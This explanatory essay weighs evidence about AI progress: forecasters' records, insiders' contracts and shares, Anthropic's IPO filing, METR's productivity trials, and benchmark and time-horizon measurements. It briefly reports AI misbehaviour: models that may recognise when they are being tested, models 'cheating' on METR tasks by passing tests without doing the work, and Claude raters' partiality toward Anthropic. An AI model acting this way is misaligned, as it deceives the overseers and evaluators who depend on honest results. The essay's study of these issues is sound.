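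An earlier tournament run by the institute gives the clearest evidence that people with little at stake can be badly wrong. In 2022 it asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics, to predict AI progress. Few superforecasters had money or careers that depended on AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. After a system did so, those forecasts scored 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Averaged across that result and three benchmark results, superforecasters had given what happened a chance of about 10 per cent, and specialists about 25 per cent.

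Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters, who had less at stake, underestimated it more. A listener in 2022 who discounted the specialists because their careers depended on AI, and trusted the superforecasters instead, would have been further from the truth. All four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so they aren't four separate tests.

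### How far a good record carries

The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions where the recent past is usually a good guide, and their skill didn't carry over to a technology that was changing quickly. Even a good record on AI may not carry over from short forecasts to long ones. Ajeya Cotra, who studies when advanced AI might arrive, came third out of 421 people in the 2025 survey. Years earlier she had built a well-known model for forecasting that date. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found she was close on spending and the price of computing power, but had assumed that better algorithms would add about 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. She had said she was least sure of this part.

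A long list of predictions may also contain less information than its length suggests. Suppose the executive who got three of ten right made all ten about the same year. If his errors have a correlation of 0.5, his ten predictions are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones under the formula for witnesses who share their errors. Starting again from Beta(2,2), his expected hit rate is then 44 per cent instead of 36, close to the 50 per cent the listener assumed before seeing any record. Another ten predictions about that year would hardly change the estimate, but ten spread over several years could change it a lot.

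## What AI insiders know, do and sign

A speaker's past accuracy matters less when they have seen something nobody else has. Staff at AI companies test models before release, watch training runs in progress and know how much of their own work AI does. This private information is the best reason to listen to them, but outsiders often can't check it when it matters most.

### How long private knowledge lasts

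Cases from 2026 give a rough idea of how long outsiders have to wait for independent tests. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 3 September, 27 days after the warning, OpenAI began releasing Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's scores on its reasoning tests. The hacking claim took longer to check because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. On 28 September, 52 days after the warning, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of a less restricted version.

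In September, OpenAI also claimed a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, from another unreleased model. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by that model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, including a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone who runs the check doesn't have to trust OpenAI about the logic, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one OpenAI describes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

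Even a correct proof doesn't show how many problems the model attempted or how much computing power it used. Solving 722 problems out of 1,000 would be far more impressive than solving 722 out of 100,000, and only OpenAI knows how many the model tried.

Internal usage is even harder to check. About a month after the period in question, Anthropic published the share of its code that Claude writes, but nobody outside the company can inspect the code to verify the figure.

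Outsiders therefore probably wait about a month or two after a company's first public statement about a particular model before they can check it. The company's lead is longer, because it knew before it made the statement, and a model it never releases may stay private indefinitely. An executive who says the next model is much better may well know, but has much less private evidence when forecasting the AI of 2030, because nobody has built those models yet.

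Insiders can also misjudge their own work. As Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic told investors that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and that the company may not discover some abilities until after release. In *אנת'רופיק מזהירה*, the Israeli news site ynet quotes the company later admitting that it had not noticed a significant acceleration in its own development while it was happening.

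### Contracts for computing power

Insiders' actions can reveal beliefs that their statements don't, provided that they would lose more than they gained by pretending. Anthropic's contracts for computing power are among the largest examples, but press reports of their value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Reporters had seen drafts of Anthropic's registration statement, which American law requires before a public share sale, before the company filed it publicly on 26 October 2026. Anthropic then amended it on 2 and 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that the earlier and later totals also cover different periods. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) added up the contracts with named suppliers, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing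 reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a wider tally by The New York Times. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the most useful breakdown of the first official total.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417bn | Chip and server rentals agreed since late 2025, without cancellable or planned contracts | Yeni Şafak |
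| About $450bn | Cloud computing agreements in a draft, over seven to ten years | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz |
| $518bn | Expected infrastructure spending over a decade, reported in September | Reuters, cited by Observer |
| About $637bn | Contracts with named suppliers in the October filing, some at their maximum value | Kahawatungu |
| Up to $807bn | Agreements for computing, chips and data centres, including conditional ones | The New York Times, cited by The Indian Express |
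| $895.4bn | All purchase commitments and leases, some running to 2045 | Amendment of 2 November, in Infobae |
| $900.9bn | The same, updated | Amendment of 10 November, in Observer |

The official totals are the best ones to use, but not all of the money is firmly committed. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, which leaves about $682 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the total also omits $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments with no fixed amount. Most of that is for Google's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

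To judge what Anthropic's leaders believe, a listener needs to know what changing their minds would cost. The company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March. Payments under that agreement are roughly $3.1 billion a month from December, so Anthropic could leave after paying about $20 billion, plus whatever it paid while SpaceXAI was still delivering the capacity.

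Infobae puts the payments due by the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, it would take in $288 billion over those 17 quarters, leaving it $159 billion short. Its cash and the money it raised in November come to about $237 billion, which would cover the gap but leave only $78 billion for salaries and other expenses. Anthropic's leaders evidently expect sales to grow, but they don't have to expect much better models, because many more customers might start using the existing ones. Someone who expected wide adoption but doubted that capabilities would keep rising might have signed many of the same contracts.

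Suppliers and lenders also bear some of the risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must make up the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt and what the equipment sells for. If Anthropic still owed $60 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Broadcom's willingness to take that risk is some evidence that it believes in Anthropic's growth. But the analyst Gil Luria thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, so it might have offered the same guarantee to win the order even if it were less confident in that growth.

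### Shares kept, shares sold and shares given up

Anthropic sold shares in its offering at $83 each on 18 November, and they opened at $111.50 the next day. Existing holders supplied only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, or 2.4 per cent, according to AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50*.

That small fraction is weak evidence of insiders' confidence, because many of them were not free to sell. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that agreements bar most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, and the seven co-founders for up to 365. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day.

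The co-founders' decisions will become more informative once the restrictions end, by November 2027. American law requires executives of listed companies to report most trades in their company's shares within two business days. But a sale under a plan made months earlier shows little about what an executive believes on the day of the trade.

The fraction of their holdings that insiders sell matters more than the total amount sold. tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?* mentions that OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion share sale in October 2025 that valued it at about $500 billion. The sale covered only 1.3 per cent of the company by value, but it would still be a worrying sign if the sellers had sold nearly all their shares.

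Employees can also give up shares by leaving, because AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest only after they have stayed for a set time. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had left before his shares vested, and he warned that AI could kill everyone. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere. His warning also implies that he expected AI to become far more capable, so it is indirect evidence of his views on scaling.

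A researcher who thought that AI had stalled might also have left, because he would have expected the shares to be worth less. The resignation is therefore hard to interpret without the stated reason, which is still only a claim. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He and Coxon may disagree less about the danger than about whether someone who sees it should work there. One departure also can't show what most of the company's roughly 5,300 people think.

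### Pauses and shelved releases

AI companies sometimes give up revenue by delaying a model. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI held back a model that had done badly in safety evaluations. Such delays are expensive for companies that must pay for computing power whether or not they have a new product to sell.

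A company's decision to withhold a model over safety concerns is evidence about safety, but it doesn't show that AI scaling still yields large gains. A model can fail a safety test because it is very capable, because it ignores instructions, or both. A company could also withhold a disappointing model and emphasise its safety problems, which sound better to investors than poor results. Outside tests could distinguish these explanations, but a company that withholds a model may also prevent such tests.

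OpenAI has put off its own share offering, and news reports differ on why. The Los Angeles Times connects the decision with growing safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Both explanations could be true, but only the first would be evidence of what OpenAI believes about danger.

### What legal liability adds

An executive who exaggerates in an interview usually risks little more than embarrassment, but a company can lose billions over a false registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document misstated an important fact or omitted one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless, whereas an investor who sues for fraud over an interview generally has to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored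 the truth. The company's directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that managed the sale are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what they endorsed.

Leaving aside later sales of the shares, the law measures an investor's loss like this:

damages per share = the lower of price paid and offer price − value at the time of the lawsuit

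Suppose a false statement comes to light and Anthropic's shares fall to $50. A buyer can claim $33 a share, whether they paid the $83 offer price or $111.50 on the exchange, because any amount paid above the offer price doesn't count. If all 980 million shares qualified, claims would total about $32 billion. The company can reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

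The threat is weaker than it appears from that sum. The company would pay most of it, so other shareholders would share the cost with the executives responsible. The Supreme Court also held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that investors suing under Section 11 must show they bought shares registered under the statement they are challenging. Employees' shares could reach the market from the first day, so people who bought on the exchange may struggle to prove that their shares were registered under that statement.

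Regulators don't guarantee the contents of a registration statement. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not ruled on the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff may still ask a company to substantiate its claims, and National Law Review tries to detect such requests by comparing successive drafts.

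Forecasts usually get special legal protection. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which shields a listed company if it attaches meaningful warnings to a forecast or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law expressly excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic had to rely on an older doctrine for its own, under which courts may dismiss a complaint about a forecast that came with specific warnings. Now that the company is listed, the safe harbour can cover its executives' forecasts when they announce quarterly results. A forecast in the October filing therefore deserves somewhat more weight than the same forecast made to shareholders next spring.

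Opinions are also safer to publish than facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) quotes one such opinion from the filing, Anthropic's belief that AI will rapidly transform every sector of the economy. The suggestion of a $40 trillion business opportunity is another. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* explains that Anthropic based this figure on an estimate of the value of all the world's knowledge work in 2025. A reader could accept that estimate and still doubt that AI will ever do more than a small part of the work.

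### What Anthropic signed and what its executives said

Anthropic's executives have long predicted rapid progress. Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he was among the most bullish people about how fast AI would improve. Contrary Research quotes him recalling that, while at OpenAI, he and some colleagues already believed that adding computing power would keep improving models almost without end. If he remembers correctly, he held that belief before he co-founded Anthropic, so his stake in the company can't have caused it.

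In the filing, Anthropic commits itself to much less. Wang and Soni report that it describes a continuous series of new models as necessary to stay at the frontier, but this isn't a promise that they will be much better. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic also warns that its growth rate "may not be sustainable". In 2025, Amodei had called the company the fastest-growing software company in history at its scale. Anthropic published the warning after quarterly growth had already slowed sharply, so investors got no advance notice of that slowdown from it.

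Executives have made their boldest predictions about AI that builds better AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030* reports that another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, thought AI might begin improving itself between 2027 and 2030.

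The amendment of 2 November contains a more immediate but more modest claim. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that it might imminently meet its safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations of future models. According to ynet, Anthropic said that no current model had crossed the threshold. People could still direct all the research after Anthropic crossed it, whereas Clark was predicting a model that could train its successor by itself. Anthropic added that even if this became technically possible, it didn't expect to be able to let Claude do it safely without meaningful human oversight.

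Readers can be fairly sure that Anthropic has the internal estimates it mentions, because it could be held liable for misstating a fact if it didn't, and a lawsuit could force it to produce the documents. It is less certain that the estimates are right. Anthropic had a reason to mention them, since describing very fast progress as a risk also attracts investors who want it.

The filing also supports some of the company's earlier figures. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) briefly announced its confidential draft, under a rule that limits what companies may say about a planned offering. Three days later it claimed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public at the time. In the November amendment, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90 per cent. Anthropic would have found it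 awkward to build on an exaggerated June figure in a document that investors can sue over, so the later figure makes the earlier one more believable. It also suggests that Amodei's forecast of 90 per cent came true inside his company about a year after the latest date he had given.

Other numbers are harder to reconcile. In June, Anthropic said its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In November, it said average daily code per engineer over the summer had been more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have grown more than fivefold in a few months, or the company may have counted differently. Neither figure measures progress in AI, because an assistant that writes needlessly long programs would also increase the volume of code.

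Anthropic's public and legal statements differ most on slowing down. On the day trading began, Amodei said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as safety required and would not give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). In the filing, the company warns that its safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to less cautious rivals (Yeni Şafak). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic had released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's September call to slow AI development.

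These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic could believe that each of its releases so far was safe. But Amodei's promise has no date or measurable threshold, so an investor would find it very hard to prove he had broken it. The warning about rivals is better evidence of what the company expects to lose by slowing down.

### Why the list of dangers is so long

A company selling shares has reason to exaggerate good news, but in the risk section of its filing it has reason to exaggerate bad news. Investors may sue if it omits a danger that later materialises, whereas listing the danger makes it harder for them to argue that they didn't know. Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common.

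A risk's presence on a company's list is weak evidence that it is serious if lawyers also list most remote risks. Suppose, as a made-up example, that they would include a danger 95 per cent of the time if it were serious and 80 per cent of the time if it were remote. A reader who began with a 10 per cent estimate that the danger was serious should raise it to only about 12 per cent after seeing it on the list. Its absence should lower the estimate to less than 3 per cent, so what a company leaves out of a long list can be more informative than what it includes.

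Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risks to humanity is more than boilerplate. Wang and Soni found that few companies, if any, had warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. In the draft they saw, Anthropic devoted about 80 of 261 pages to risks, while SpaceX, which owns a competing AI business, had devoted about 38 of 277. Still, Anthropic's founders had been talking about extinction for years, and leaving it out would have drawn an obvious complaint. The warning therefore mostly repeats their public position and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic actually plays down the danger in the filing to look like a normal company.

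The most informative sentences in a risk section are often about the past. American courts have treated a warning that something "may" happen as misleading when the company knew that it already had. Lawyers therefore have a reason to change the tense when an event occurs, and a reason not to claim an event that never took place. Anthropic's admission that it had already failed to notice its research speeding up is stronger evidence than a warning that it might, because investors could challenge the admission in court.

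## Checking claims against independent measurement

Outsiders can often check a claim about AI by measuring the same thing themselves, without waiting years for a lawsuit that could force Anthropic to prove what it told investors. The check is less useful if it could be wrong for the same reason as the original claim.

### Sources whose errors have different causes

Triangulation means comparing sources whose errors have different causes. Separate measurements can share an error. If a company and a university both score a model on a test with a faulty answer key, they will agree on the wrong number, even though only the company has a stake in the result.

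In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) describes how the main kinds of evidence about AI tend to fail. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they favour tasks that are easy to mark and may overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Randomised trials can come closer to real work, but they are expensive and their results are hard to translate into other quantities. Usage records cover far more people, but people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Surveys can cover almost any topic, but people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

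Two sources are especially useful together when they are likely to err in opposite directions. Suppose a survey that probably overstates AI's help finds that it doubles programmers' output, and a trial that probably understates it finds a gain of 10 per cent. The true gain is probably between 10 and 100 per cent. If both sources probably overstated the gain and both found that output doubled, their agreement would suggest only an upper limit.

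Outside tests also vary in how independent they are of the company. If the company chose the test, it may have picked one that suits its model. If it ran the test, it chose the settings, such as how long the model could work on each problem. If it paid for the test, the evaluator may want to be hired again. A company with access to the answers could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident.

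A company that can block publication can distort the record even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators' scores for a model vary around its true score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the company releases only the scores above the true one. The published scores will then be about 4 points too high on average.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who use AI know if it saves them time. Those who use it every day seem well placed to know, and most have no reason to lie about it. Researchers at METR recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

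Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported their own times.

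Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

The researchers also asked experts to predict the result. Economists expected a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, expected 38 per cent. The economists had much less to gain from AI's success, so a financial stake doesn't explain why both groups were wrong.

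The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on people who already knew their projects very well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't help in this one. A critic who cites the 19 per cent slowdown as a fact about AI in late 2026 ignores that warning.

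METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

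METR thinks AI probably was saving programmers time by then, but considers these figures a poor guide to how much. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

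Omissions like these can hide nearly all the benefit. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64 per cent. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will find no saving.

An outside analyst's work on the same data suggests that the programmers' expectations had some predictive value. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a time saving of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

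METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, probably errs the other way. The typical respondent among 349 technical workers said AI made tasks three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The two gains differ because people use AI for extra tasks that matter little. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building interactive charts that would once have taken a week, though the project hardly needed them.

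Seven respondents answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR found public examples of two of these respondents' work and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it studied. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate, or they may have overcorrected.

Records of use can also mislead if they count the extra code but not the extra repairs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains were still present in May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster.

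### When a company's score meets an outside one

Companies can mislead readers with accurate scores. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o. The company reported a score of 88.7 per cent on a general-knowledge test, higher than its rivals' scores, but had prompted only its own model to reason step by step. Without that prompting, GPT-4o scored 87.2 per cent. Chan thinks specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, but the headline claims that companies base on them are often misleading.

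The dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, involved both funding and settings. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2 per cent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have been more open. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was keeping some back so it could check.

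When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 per cent. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the answers. The released model was a different version from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems. OpenAI's original chart also included a score close to 10 per cent for less generous settings. Even if OpenAI never used the answers, customers who expected 25 per cent got a model that did much worse.

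Epoch AI controlled the test, but it still found faults in 42 per cent of the problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the 43 problems in the hardest tier, so this tier can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Changing only the settings produced a larger gap on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The test is run through a harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

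Both scores are genuine, but they measure different things. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure, so it is the one to use for comparing Astra with another company's model. The higher score shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. The best score when the test came out in March was about half of one per cent, so progress was very fast by either score. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

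A company can also get an inflated score from an independent test by taking it many times and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to make public. If 27 versions were equally good and luck typically shifted each rating by 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

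The site's operators disputed how much difference private testing made and said their policy was public. New votes after a model's release should also remove much of the luck from its score. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a smaller AI company whose models were on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the result.

The faults in SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, distort scores in both directions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of those, or 82 problems, rejected correct solutions, so a good programmer might get no credit on 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would make their scores too high. A very high score may therefore reflect memorised answers. Where forecasters overestimated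 progress on this test, the problems that reject correct solutions may explain part of their error.

OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it had some reason to defend the benchmark. But Anthropic, its main rival, had held the top score at the end of 2025, which gave OpenAI a reason to discredit it. Epoch AI, which had no model of its own to promote, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

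### Two running records of progress

Single tests wear out, so two organisations keep longer records. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−s(C − D))]

where *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare two models that have few tests in common.

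Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 on its index in August 2025 and Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of nearly 16 points a year. The average since September 2024 had been about 14, so progress in released models has stayed close to its recent trend. The index can't correct for errors that most of its benchmarks share, such as a bias toward tasks that computers can mark.

METR's time horizons use a more familiar unit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The curve can be written as

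chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^k]

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the time on 4-hour tasks. Those are roughly the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at "at least" 16 hours in May 2026.

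METR measures people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee might do the same task much faster. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do two days of an employee's normal work.

The tasks also no longer measure the latest models reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that it has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR considers any figure above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

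Newer figures also depend on how METR treats cheating, when a model passes a test without doing the task. Suppose a model attempts a set of long tasks 20 times, succeeds honestly 8 times, cheats 5 times and fails 7 times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 65 per cent if it counts as success and 53 per cent if METR leaves those attempts out. The model's 50 per cent horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer otherwise. METR didn't regard its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust.

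Even a precise time horizon would be a slightly uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only a little harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Sceptics can fairly say that the chart exaggerates some of the earlier progress, but the same correction makes the later gains more impressive.

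On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to choosing a research direction than fixing a bug is, though METR's staff may have judged the designs harshly because designing such tests is their own job.

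### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The claim that AI is accelerating its own development is the hardest to check, because AI companies hold most of the evidence. Counting code is the simplest way to measure the effect, but one of the worst. Anthropic itself calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude models have shown some partiality towards Anthropic in other tests. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

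Anthropic was more cautious about the overall pace, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

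METR then examined the question from inside the company, interviewing about 15 staff between 12 August and 29 October and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Its researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

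METR's outside check supported Anthropic's claim and gave a slightly higher figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for the same acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it is unlikely that they simply found what they were looking for. But METR used Anthropic's index and data, so it could catch a mistake in the company's reasoning more easily than a mistake in the scores.

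The result also depends on the method and on which models are compared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low. For example, if Anthropic's score appeared to rise by 10 points a year before and by 19 now, the acceleration would be 1.9, but if the true earlier rate was 14, it would be only 1.36.

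Finding the cause of the acceleration is even harder. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, that would mean AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. They could both be right, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic gained some of its speed by catching up with rivals, who had already shown what was possible.

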